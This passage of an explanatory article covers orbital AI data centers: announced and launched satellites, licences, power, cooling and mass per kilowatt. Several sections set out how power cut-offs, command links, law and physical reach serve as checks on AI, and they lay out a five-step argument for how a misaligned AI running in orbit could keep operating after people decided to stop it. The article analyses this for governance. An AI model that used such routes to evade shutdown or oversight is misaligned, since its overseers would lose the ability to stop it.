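# Orbital data centers: AI computing beyond the power grid and its controls

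## What an orbital data center is, and why independence from the grid matters

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, used mainly for general computing and powered by its own solar panels. Almost every satellite carries a computer, but it is usually small and supports another task, such as relaying calls or photographing crops. SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and several smaller companies have announced plans for orbital data centers, mainly to run artificial intelligence (AI). The idea also interests people who worry about losing control of AI, because these computers would not need the electricity grid.

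*Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) defines a data center on the ground as a facility that houses fast computers and processes large amounts of data for other organizations. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the computing happens in one of these buildings. The building needs electricity, a way to remove the heat from its chips, and a network connection. The largest campuses need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

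A satellite has to carry everything that a ground site draws from its surroundings. Solar panels replace the grid connection, and batteries cover any minutes in shadow. Radiators shed the heat as infrared light, since there is no air or water to carry it away. Thrusters hold the orbit and avoid other objects, and radio or laser terminals exchange data with Earth and neighboring satellites. Engineers call the electricity that reaches the chips IT power. It is always less than the panels produce, because the rest of the spacecraft needs some too. In *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) defines a node as the smallest spacecraft that an operator can deploy on its own and that delivers a stated amount of IT power. He calculates that one gigawatt of IT power would take 10,000 nodes of 100 kilowatts each, before any spares.

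Nearly all the proposals use low Earth orbit, at altitudes up to about 2,000 kilometers. A satellite a few hundred kilometers up circles the planet in about an hour and a half, and on most paths it spends a good part of each orbit in Earth's shadow, where its panels produce no power. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night, which keeps it in sunlight almost all the time. The gravity of Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of a suitably tilted orbit by just under one degree a day. This is the rate needed to keep the orbit facing the Sun as Earth travels around it.

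Near-constant sunlight is the companies' first selling point. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, announced Google's research project on the idea and claimed that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, with less need for heavy batteries. The research group Forethought, in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), estimates the advantage at three to five times. Google's figure is an upper limit based on an unspecified location on Earth, whereas Forethought compares the orbit with a good solar site, where a sensible competitor would build.

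The second selling point is speed. Turyshev cites estimates that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and will use 325 to 580 in 2028, raising their average load from about 20 gigawatts to between 37 and 66. He says that getting firm power to a particular place by a particular date is usually a bigger obstacle than the yearly total of energy. It requires transmission lines, transformers and connection studies. Waits for a grid connection reach five years in many parts of the United States, according to Forethought, and Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) gives a range of five to 15 years for the worst-placed projects. New power plants take longer to build than the data centers they would supply. Rick Ward, founder of a startup that makes small computers for satellites, told Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects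 Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, that a data center takes about two years to build; the last two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia took 15.

Data centers on the ground also face local opposition. Ward explains that a data center may be worth a lot to the country but only a little to the town that hosts it. Forethought cites an industry tracker which found that local resistance had blocked or delayed over $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025, and in November 2026 voters in ten states backed restrictions. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sums up the pitch for orbit, where a company has no land to buy, no ground-based power plant to build and no overloaded grid to join. The company can also get permission from a few federal agencies once and keep launching under it, while each building on the ground needs its own approvals.

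These motives are real, though the companies have an interest in exaggerating the drawbacks of building on Earth. Forethought judges that permits and grid queues are a growing problem but do not yet limit construction, because builders can put gas turbines on the site. Musk's AI company xAI had its Memphis data center running in 122 days.

### Training and inference

AI data centers train models and run them. In training, thousands of chips adjust billions of numbers in small steps and share their results at every step, so a slow connection between chips holds up the whole run. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. One request rarely depends on another, so a modest group of chips can handle each one alone. Forethought regards inference as the natural fit for satellites, and Nvidia intends the computer it designed for SpaceX's satellites to do some of this work,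 according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a paper on the University of Virginia's national security site, predicts instead that training will move to orbit first because no user is waiting for a reply. The distinction also matters for control, because a large training run is conspicuous and people can stop it partway, while a finished model is a file that any machine with enough memory can run.

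### Electricity as a check on AI

On the ground, someone can shut down a data center by opening a breaker, the switch that cuts an electrical circuit. The chips stop once the batteries and backup generators run out. The utility can also cut the power from outside the site. To protect its grid, Texas requires by law that new sites drawing 75 megawatts or more install shutoff equipment as a condition of connection, and it allows utilities to disconnect them when the grid is so short of power that it has to cut off some customers, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports the provision's nickname, the "kill switch".

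The Texas legislators had blackouts in mind, but the same switch appeals to people who worry about a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might tamper with software controls, but it would have much less to tamper with if a person could cut its power by throwing a breaker by hand.

The grid is also a slower check on AI, one that works without anyone deciding to cut the power, because power plants, pipelines and lines need people to run them. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, uses this to argue against the scenario in which an AI kills everyone without warning, since killing the power plants' human operators would shut down the AI too. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defined a population of AI systems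 as self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She says today's systems clearly fall short, and would need robots to maintain the power infrastructure just to avoid powering down.

People disagree about how long that protection will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20. They disagree mainly about physical labor. Lee points to jobs such as climbing telephone poles or tending a mine in Chile, where a machine may do 99% of the task and still need a person on the spot for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Solar panels matter to this argument because they reduce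 the labor needed to produce power, without the daily fuel and crew that a gas plant requires.

Even on the ground, cutting the power is a weaker check than it looks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that once a dangerous AI helps to run power grids, communications and finance, switching it off may do more harm than a society can bear. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single organization may keep the legal right and physical access to stop a system but have no workable way to do without it. If a system has spread onto personal computers, there is no single building to disconnect. For that case, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a subject for further research, along with weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Cutting the power works best against a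 model that runs at a few large, known sites and that people can do without.

### Four kinds of independence

People who describe a computer as beyond anyone's control may mean any of four things, and one can be true of a computer without the others.

Energy independence means a site makes its own electricity and needs neither a grid nor deliveries of fuel. A farmhouse with solar panels and enough batteries has it. Installing gas turbines did not make the xAI site in Memphis energy independent, because whoever controls the gas supply can still stop the turbines.

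Operational independence means that a site keeps working for a given length of time without commands, data, parts or launches from outside. A recording instrument left on a glacier with a battery and no radio is operationally independent for one season. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would be operationally independent forever.

A computer is outside the law's reach if no authority can order it stopped and expect someone to carry out the order. A server in a country that ignores foreign courts is outside the reach of those courts, but the local police can still enter the building and shut it down.

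A machine is outside physical reach when it is too far away for anyone to get there in time to unplug or destroy it. The space probe Voyager 1 has been out of reach for decades, but NASA's engineers have continued to control it by sending commands.

A solar-powered data center in a remote desert, with enough panels and batteries to run through the night, has energy independence, so no utility can switch it off. It still needs a cable or a dish to be useful, and it needs technicians. Forethought notes that when Meta ran a cluster of 16,384 chips on the ground, the hardware failed 419 times in 54 days. The desert site is also in some country's territory, and police can drive there and shut it down. Energy independence removes one lever, meaning one of the things people control that can stop or limit a computing site. The network connection, the spare parts and the law remain as levers.

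Ordinary communications satellites are also independent of the grid, and were long before anyone proposed putting AI data centers in orbit, but nobody considers them beyond human control. An operator on Earth monitors the satellite's health, updates its software, adjusts its orbit and eventually retires it. The operator sends commands over a radio channel called the command link, using the antennas, control centers, networks and staff that make up the ground segment. The operator works under a government licence. Unlike the desert site, however, the satellite is out of the physical reach of police.

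### The escape argument

The fear that orbital computing would put a misaligned AI beyond human control draws on all four notions. The argument has the following steps.

1. Computers in orbit make their own power.
2. Companies can launch enough of them to matter.
3. The computers can run without the ground.
4. No authority can effectively order them stopped.
5. Force cannot reach them in time.

If all five hold, a misaligned AI that was running in orbit could go on running after people had decided to stop it.

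Premise 1 removes the breaker as a means of control, and premises 3 to 5 remove the command link, the court order and the weapon, respectively. Premise 2 concerns quantity, and "enough to matter" could mean two very different amounts. Forethought asks when orbit might hold a meaningful share of the world's new computing, for example more than 10% of added capacity. A single dangerous system whose only goal was to survive might need a small fraction of that.

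The argument comes from several sources, some of which had a commercial interest in it. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary on a legal news site, expresses the worry behind premise 4. The Space Review cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which no nation can claim Earth orbit as its own. The boldest version of premises 4 and 5 comes from an orbital-computing company in TechRadar's *Building gigawatt data centers in the US is becoming increasingly difficult*. To reassure customers, the company says that police with a warrant can raid any data center on the ground but not one in orbit, and that an enemy trying to degrade its network would have to disable hundreds or thousands of satellites at the same time. In the same passage, it acknowledges that a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that launched it,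 so its claim is mainly about physical reach, and the launching country's law still applies.

Premises 3 and 4 also depend on each other. A court or regulator acts on a satellite through its operator, who controls it through the command link. If the computers could run without support from the ground and ignored commands sent from it, a valid order might have no effect. As long as they depend on the ground, an order to the people who run the antennas may be enough.

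## What has been launched, licensed and announced

Companies have described orbital computing projects ranging from one kilowatt to more than 20 gigawatts, but most of the large ones do not exist yet. In the United States, a company usually announces a project publicly, then applies to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio. SpaceX waited most of 2026 for the FCC's answer. The company also has to build the satellites and buy launches on a working rocket. The second premise of the escape argument, that companies can launch enough computers to matter, depends on how many projects have completed these steps.

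### Data-center chips in orbit

Starcloud, an American startup founded in 2024, launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, in November 2025. The satellite carries an Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind used in AI data centers on the ground. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarized an interview with a Starcloud founder just before the launch, gives the satellite's mass as 60 kilograms and its power as about one kilowatt. The satellite has five Nvidia GPUs, but chief executive Philip Johnston said in *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that "the H100 is the one that gets the press".

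Starcloud claims on its website that in December 2025 it became the first to run a version of Google's Gemini in space and the first to train a language model there. On the same page, however, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis congratulates the company for running Gemma, Google's family of smaller models that anyone can download. The model it trained was NanoGPT, a very small one by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Outsiders have not verified these claims, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*.

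A few months into the flight, Johnston said in the podcast that the H100 had not needed a restart, though he thought the power delivery and the solid-state drives might need more attention. The chip cannot run continuously because Starcloud's engineers submerged the whole motherboard in a material that melts as it absorbs heat, which works only for a while.

The one-kilowatt figure probably applies to short bursts too. GeekWire reported that the next satellite, Starcloud-2, would generate about 100 times as much power as the first. Starcloud-2 is an eight-kilowatt design, so if that ratio is right, the panels on Starcloud-1 produce less than 100 watts, and the satellite has to charge its batteries before the H100 can run.

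A satellite from Google's Suncatcher research project reached orbit on October 1, 2026, on a shared SpaceX flight with 130 payloads. It is about the size of a refrigerator and holds four of Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units, which together have roughly the computing power of one data-center server, according to Scripps News. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports that its solar arrays produce around one kilowatt. Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* explains that this is too little to run all four chips together, so the satellite runs one at a time for about 20 minutes. Travis Beals, who leads the project, told the New York Times that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool. Power and heat may both limit how much the chips can run. If the satellite ran one session per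 orbit, a single chip would be working about a fifth of the time.

Google announced its first result on October 30. Engineers had asked Gemma 4, a model installed before launch, for a haiku, and the satellite sent the poem down as it passed over Svalbard in Norway. The model later wrote limericks and reports on the state of its hardware, according to Mediasat's *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (2026). In *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, Beals (2026) claimed the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit. The claim is narrow, since Starcloud had run a Google model on a GPU ten months earlier. Google expects to use the satellite for about a year, and it could stay in orbit for several more before burning up.

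These flights show that a chip built for an air-conditioned data center can survive a rocket launch, start up in a vacuum and answer a request from the ground. They are weaker evidence that a business could run there. The Ritz Herald's *Google Satellite Returns First AI Response From Orbit* lists training, continuous work on several chips and the transfer of large amounts of data as things Google has yet to test. Starcloud's training run does not show that large models can be trained in orbit, because it used NanoGPT, which fits on one chip, and large models are too big for that. Johnston told Foust, in *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, that the company would not be training models in space "anytime soon".

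A single chip is also too small a sample to measure reliability. At the failure rate of Meta's cluster on the ground, one chip would fail about once in 2,100 days of work, or nearly six years. An H100 on the ground would therefore most likely run for its first few months without failing. Even if chips in orbit failed five times as often, Starcloud's would still have had a good chance of not failing so far, especially since it has not been running full time.

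### Smaller computers in orbit

Other satellites carry less powerful processors, mostly to sort data before sending it to Earth. Kepler, which runs a relay network for other spacecraft, switched on shared computing across ten satellites in March 2026, using 40 of Nvidia's small Jetson Orin modules, according to *Starcloud compute at source* by the investment research firm Sacra. Axiom launched two data center nodes inside Kepler's network on January 11, 2026, and is marketing them to national security and commercial customers, according to Sacra's *Kepler and Axiom Normalize Orbital Procurement*.

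China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Forethought. It has more satellites than either American demonstration, and Forethought treats it as a competitor to Google and SpaceX.

India's TakeMe2Space ran more than 20 experiments on a satellite it launched in December 2024. A rocket failure destroyed its second satellite in January 2026 (Jacob, 2026, *TakeMe2Space sets course for orbital data centre, plans six satellites*). The company had booked its third on the same October flight as Google's prototype.

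The market for processing satellite data in orbit already has paying customers, and it does not depend on chatbots becoming cheap to run there. An imaging satellite collects far more data than it can send down during its brief passes over an antenna, so picking out the useful parts in orbit saves time. Johnston told Foust that Starcloud can charge 100 or even 1,000 times as much per GPU-hour for this work as for ordinary computing, but that the market is much smaller.

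### Satellites with a launch agreement

Starcloud-2 is behind schedule. Starcloud promised on its website that the satellite would be fully operational by 2026, and GeekWire reported an October 2026 launch date. When the company raised $250 million in August, it had instead booked two Starcloud-2 satellites of eight kilowatts each on shared flights in 2027, according to The Next Web. The delay postpones the first test of the company's large folding radiator, which should let the chips run without long breaks. GeekWire reported that the design included several H100s and one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

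Starcloud also advertises the satellite as a cloud service "fully independent of Earth". The satellite's electricity supply is independent, but Starcloud and its customers on Earth would still need antennas on the ground.

Google's plans have changed less. *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (Via Satellite, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Google intended to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with Planet Labs, which operates imaging satellites, and to test laser links between satellites. Google has since launched one satellite early and plans to launch a linked pair with more power in 2027, if the current one withstands heat and radiation.

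On November 19, 2026, Google and Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, announced a larger order. According to Mediasat's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites* (2026), a New Glenn rocket will carry only Suncatcher satellites in the first quarter of 2029, each with about the computing capacity of a data-center rack. The companies have not disclosed the price or the number of satellites. *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) still calls the project a long-term moonshot. The rocket itself is a risk because a New Glenn exploded in May. In early October, Blue Origin was promising to fly again before the end of the year.

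Two smaller firms have also said which rocket they plan to use. TakeMe2Space has a place on a SpaceX Falcon 9 in late 2028 for two 100-kilogram satellites. Each will have 1.5 kilowatts of power and ten Nvidia Thor GPUs, and a laser link will let them share work. Orbital, a Los Angeles startup, plans to launch its first test satellite on a Falcon 9 in 2027, according to the newsletter longform.social.

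Beyond these flights, launch agreements are scarce. SpaceX plans to retire Falcon 9 in 2028 and replace it with Starship, a much larger rocket, but as of August 2026 no Starship had flown twice. Johnston told TechCrunch that it would be "challenging" if Starcloud could not book SpaceX flights in 2029. Starcloud has not said whether it has a contract for any launch after 2027.

### Licences and applications

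SpaceX has the largest licence by far. In late November 2026 the FCC approved the company's plan for Starmind, a constellation of one million AI satellites, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia, yörüngeye veri merkezleri yerleştirmek için SpaceX ile anlaştı*. Experts quoted in the article say this could multiply the number of satellites in orbit by 50. SpaceX expects to launch the first Starmind satellites in 2027.

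SpaceX's AI1 satellite design has a wingspan of 230 feet, slightly more than a Boeing 747's, and about as much computing capacity as a 200-kilowatt satellite that Starcloud is designing. SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that mass production will start at the end of 2027 at the earliest. A million satellites of that size would have a combined capacity of about 200 gigawatts, ten times the average load of all American data centers in 2023.

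On December 1, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer for these satellites. SpaceX will install it in Starmind, and other companies may be able to use it too, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). It links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as many as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack for data centers on the ground. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nvidia ra mắt siêu máy tính cho trung tâm dữ liệu* says that it weighs half a tonne and takes up a third of the ground version's space, but TRT Haber says that it is a third smaller. Nobody has said how many Starmind satellites will carry it.

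Companies on the ground run large models on racks like Kyber Galaxy's, so a single satellite could probably hold and run a whole one. Google's prototype, which runs one chip at a time, is limited to much smaller models.

Starcloud, which had 25 employees in August, has applied to the FCC for 88,000 satellites. The FCC had not approved the application when the company raised money that month. Starcloud wants each satellite to weigh about three tons and have 200 kilowatts of power, for a total of about 20 gigawatts. It plans to build 100 a week, and its application form, *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026), gives an expected life of five years. At that rate, the company would have about 26,000 satellites in orbit when the first ones began to wear out, and new ones would then only replace losses. That fleet would have about five gigawatts, a quarter of the planned total.

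Blue Origin has filed for a constellation of 51,600 satellites. Bezos has said that data centers of a gigawatt or more will be in space in ten or more years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also backed the idea, and Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Cowboy Space is planning a constellation too.

Johnston told Foust that Starcloud had signed an agreement to provide ten gigawatts from the early 2030s to Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI. To keep that much in orbit, Starcloud would have to double its planned production rate and use a rocket that does not yet carry commercial satellites. Sacra described Starcloud as having no revenue, so the agreement is better evidence of data center builders' demand for more power than of Starcloud's ability to supply it.

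### Capacity in orbit and on the ground

The table lists the projects by how far they have progressed. The power figures come from companies or reporters and cover a whole satellite, so the chips receive less. A dash means that the sources named in the row do not give a figure.

| Project | Date | Chips | Power | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | Five Nvidia GPUs, one an H100 | About 1 kW, in bursts | In orbit | TBPN Digest, Sequoia Capital |
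| Google Suncatcher prototype | October 1, 2026 | Four TPUs, one running at a time | About 1 kW | In orbit | Scripps News, Business Today |
| Kepler | March 2026 (switched on) | 40 Jetson Orin modules on ten satellites | – | In orbit | Sacra |
| Axiom | January 11, 2026 | – | – | Two nodes in orbit | Sacra |
| Three-Body (China) | – | – | – | 12 satellites in orbit | Forethought |
| Starcloud-2 | 2027 | Several H100s and a Blackwell, as first planned | 8 kW each | Two satellites, launches booked | The Next Web, GeekWire |
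| Google linked pair | 2027 | TPUs | More than the prototype | Planned | Business Today |
| TakeMe2Space pair | Late 2028 | Ten Nvidia Thor GPUs each | 1.5 kW each | Launch booked | Jacob |
| Google's New Glenn order | Early 2029 | About one rack of TPUs each | – | Launch agreement, number undisclosed | Mediasat |
| SpaceX Starmind | From 2027 | Kyber Galaxy, on an unknown number | About 200 kW each (AI1) | Licence for one million | TRT Haber, SiliconANGLE |
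| Starcloud constellation | – | – | 200 kW each | Application for 88,000 | The Next Web, Foust |

Starcloud-1 and Google's prototype together have about two kilowatts of power. A one-gigawatt campus on the ground has 500,000 times as much and runs day and night, while the two satellites work in short sessions.

The total computing power in orbit is still tiny compared with the campus's, even with generous guesses for the other satellites. Kepler's 40 modules would draw four kilowatts at 100 watts each, which is high for chips of that type. If Axiom's two nodes and the 12 Chinese satellites had ten kilowatts each, more than Starcloud-2 will have, everything in orbit would total 146 kilowatts, about one part in 7,000 of the campus's power.

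The flights that Starcloud and TakeMe2Space have booked would add 19 kilowatts by the end of 2028. Google's satellites may well add more in 2029, since a single modern rack of AI chips on the ground can draw over 100 kilowatts.

Matching the one-gigawatt campus would take 5,000 satellites of 200 kilowatts each, or more once the spacecraft's own power needs are included. Johnston expects one Starship to carry 50 of his satellites, so a gigawatt would take at least 100 flights. SpaceX's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, all on Falcon 9. Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030.

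## Power, cooling and mass per kilowatt

The escape argument's first premise is that computers in orbit make their own power, as nearly every working satellite does. But AI chips use far more power than a satellite's usual equipment, and the satellite must shed nearly all of it as heat. Starcloud-1 and Google's prototype each produce about a kilowatt and run their chips in short sessions, while SpaceX and Starcloud are designing satellites of about 200 kilowatts that would compute around the clock. The weight of the panels, batteries and radiators largely determines how many of these larger satellites a rocket can carry.

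### Sunlight and losses

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces it, so a panel that faced the Sun all year would receive about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Suncatcher project, compares this with a panel at mid-latitude on Earth to get the company's figure of up to eight times as much energy. An eighth of 11,900 is about 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, or four a day, which is plausible for a fixed panel in the northern United States.

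The panel on the ground produces nothing at night. Even under a clear noon sky the air blocks about a quarter of the light, and in the morning and evening the light arrives at a slant through much more air. Clouds block more. A desert panel that tracks the Sun avoids some of these losses, which helps explain Forethought's lower estimate.

Much of what the panels in orbit produce never reaches the chips. Turyshev works through a satellite that delivers one megawatt of IT power:

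1. Pumps, radios, pointing and power conversion add a quarter, so the satellite uses 1.25 megawatts.
2. Wiring and converters between the panels and everything else lose 8%, which raises the requirement to 1.36 megawatts.
3. The panels are out of full sunlight 5% of the time, and batteries return only 90% of the energy that goes into them. Making up for this takes 1.44 megawatts.
4. Radiation and temperature swings wear out solar cells. If they end the mission at 85% of their original output, the satellite has to launch with 1.69 megawatts of panels.

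At 300 watts per square meter, those panels cover 5,640 square meters, slightly more than an American football field. Each kilowatt at the chips takes nearly 1.7 kilowatts of new panels, and much of the disagreement about the mass of these satellites comes from confusing kilowatts at the chips with kilowatts of new panels.

### Eclipses and batteries

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit still passes through Earth's shadow for part of the year. At 600 kilometers, its path misses the poles by about eight degrees, and Earth's axis is tilted by 23 degrees. Around one of the two solstices these angles add up, so sunlight hits the orbit at a slant and the satellite passes through the shadow behind one pole on every lap. Turyshev lists the eclipses at 600 kilometers as approximately zero, but his formula gives up to about 20 minutes per lap at that altitude, during a season of about three months. Google's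 proposed cluster of 81 satellites, at 650 kilometers, would have much the same problem. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), Bargatin, Jin and colleagues put the lowest dawn-dusk orbit that stays in sunlight all year at about 1,600 kilometers.

During an eclipse, the operator can run the computers on batteries or stop computing until sunlight returns. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that each megawatt needs 4.9 to 9.7 metric tons of batteries, excluding spares, which corresponds to about 35 minutes of shadow. By the same arithmetic, a 20-minute eclipse would require three to six tons per megawatt. If the satellite stopped computing instead, it would lose less than 6% of the year's computing even if every eclipse in the season lasted the full 20 minutes, though it would still need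 a small battery for its radios, heaters and controls.

Other orbits need heavier batteries. At 550 kilometers in an ordinary tilted orbit, a satellite can spend 36 minutes of every 95 in shadow. It would need the full five to ten tons of batteries per megawatt and, under Turyshev's assumptions, about 57% more panels to recharge them. The batteries would also go through about 27,500 charge cycles in five years. Batteries last longer when they discharge only partway, so engineers use 30% to 80% of the capacity they launch. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, eclipses come only in certain seasons but last up to 69 minutes, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives a battery mass of 9.6 to 19.2 tons per megawatt.

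### Heat in a vacuum

People often assume that cooling is easy in orbit because space is cold. On Earth a cold place does cool things, since cold air or water touches a warm object and carries its heat away. A vacuum contains almost nothing to do the carrying, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. Heat can leave a satellite only as infrared light, at a rate that depends on the satellite's own surface:

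power = area × emissivity × σT⁴

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. Emissivity, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off at the same temperature. The cold of deep space matters only because the sky, at 2.7 kelvins, radiates just a few millionths of a watt per square meter back to the surface. An even colder sky would make no practical difference.

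The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. A perfect radiator at 370 K (97 °C) emits 1,063 watts per square meter, so shedding 100 kilowatts takes 94 square meters of surface, or a 47-square-meter panel that radiates from both sides. At 300 K (27 °C), it emits only 459 watts per square meter and needs 218 square meters of surface to shed the same heat.

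A real radiator sheds less heat. Turyshev assumes an emissivity of 0.9 and takes off another 15% because parts of the spacecraft block the radiator's view of the sky. He also subtracts 150 watts per square meter for heat the radiator absorbs from sunlight, Earth's infrared emission and the rest of the satellite. The last column of the table applies his assumptions to 100 kilowatts of heat.

| Radiator temperature | Perfect radiator | With losses and absorbed heat |
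|---|---|---|
| 370 K (97 °C) | 94 m² | 151 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 118 m² | 200 m² |
| 333 K (60 °C) | 143 m² | 260 m² |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 218 m² | 497 m² |

A cool radiator emits less heat than a hot one, so absorbing 150 watts cancels a much larger share of its output. Engineers therefore try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun, at right angles to the solar panels.

A radiator sheds more heat per square metre when it runs hotter, and Musk has claimed that 370 K is a normal operating temperature for a GPU. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), the computer scientist van Berkel uses that temperature for the radiator and finds passive cooling of 100 kilowatts plausible. His calculation leaves out emissivity, absorbed heat and the transfer of heat from the chip to the radiator.

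Heat passes from the chip through its packaging into a metal plate, and then through a pumped liquid or a heat pipe to the radiator. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a fluid boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, and a wick draws the liquid back without a pump. Google's design uses heat pipes. Because heat flows only from hot to cold, the temperature drops at every stage, so the radiator is always cooler than the chip.

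Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, estimate the temperature drop for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which has a limit of 105 °C. With coolant at 60 °C, the inside of the chip is already at 103 to 105 °C. If they are right, a chip with that kind of cooling would overheat long before its radiator reached Musk's 97 °C. A radiator at 60 °C has to be about 50% larger than one at 97 °C in the ideal case, and about 70% larger after losses. Better cooling could narrow the gap, and the same authors speculate about a system that would allow a radiator at 80 °C.

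Satellites already run into these limits with much smaller computers, as the short sessions on Google's prototype show. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a Chinese satellite, BUPT-1, where heat and available energy limited how much the commercial processors could do. It also describes a model that interprets images in orbit, which overheating interrupted, so the software had to save its work and resume later. Neither satellite carries anything like the radiators that companies plan for their data centers, so these results show what happens without good cooling but give little evidence about whether large radiators will work.

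### How much a kilowatt weighs

In Turyshev's example of a single one-megawatt satellite, the panels weigh 16.9 tons and the 2,500 square meters of radiators weigh 12.5 tons, or 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt of IT power together. The structure, thrusters, radios, shielding and computer packaging add 5 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt, for a total of 34 to 59. This leaves out batteries, which would add another three to six if sized for a 20-minute eclipse. He uses the single satellite only for the calculation. For a more realistic group of 20 satellites with 100 kilowatts each, plus four for communications, he gets about 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

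Musk wrote in February 2026, when he announced SpaceX's merger with xAI, that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Gaalema and colleagues give SpaceX's goal as 100 to 150 kilowatts per ton, or 7 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Starcloud plans a 200-kilowatt satellite weighing about three tons, or about 15 kilograms per kilowatt.

SpaceX's existing satellites weigh more per kilowatt than its goal. The Google paper estimates that a Starlink V2 mini, an internet satellite, weighs 575 kilograms and has 28 kilowatts of solar panels, or about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel assumes a heavier V2 mini with more power and gets the same ratio. He also gets 20 for the larger V3 design, which he puts at 2,000 kilograms and 100 kilowatts, but only by assuming that its panels turn 30% of sunlight into electricity. Gaalema and colleagues assume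 18%, which gives the V3 about 60 kilowatts and a ratio of about 34.

Part of the gap between Starlink and Turyshev's estimate comes from the different units. If each kilowatt at the chips takes 1.69 kilowatts of new panels, Starlink's 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power becomes about 35 kilograms per kilowatt of IT power, near the bottom of Turyshev's range. The agreement is partly luck, because a Starlink satellite carries antennas and batteries in place of the computer and bigger radiators that an AI satellite would carry.

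Musk and Turyshev differ mostly on how light the hardware can get. Turyshev assumes panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram, compared with about 62 for the newest panels on the International Space Station. The lightest panels in the survey he cites produce 165. Even those would weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt of IT power, which is Musk's whole allowance and leaves nothing for radiators.

Reaching 10 kilograms per kilowatt would take several improvements at once. Panels that produced 500 watts per kilogram would weigh 3.4 kilograms per kilowatt of IT power. Radiators at 370 K, built at the lightest weight Turyshev considers, would add 3.8. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy computer reportedly weighs half a tonne, or 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt on a 200-kilowatt satellite. That leaves about 300 grams per kilowatt for the structure, thrusters, propellant and radios. SpaceX could reduce the losses that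 Turyshev assumes, and it is building enough satellites to justify custom parts, so 10 may be reachable eventually, but the first satellites will probably weigh more per kilowatt.

Mass per kilowatt determines how many rockets a given amount of computing needs, which matters for the second premise of the escape argument. At Musk's figure, a gigawatt of computing weighs 10,000 tons and would take about 50 flights of a Starship that carries 200 tons. At Turyshev's 49 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take about 245.

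### Two designs meant to save mass

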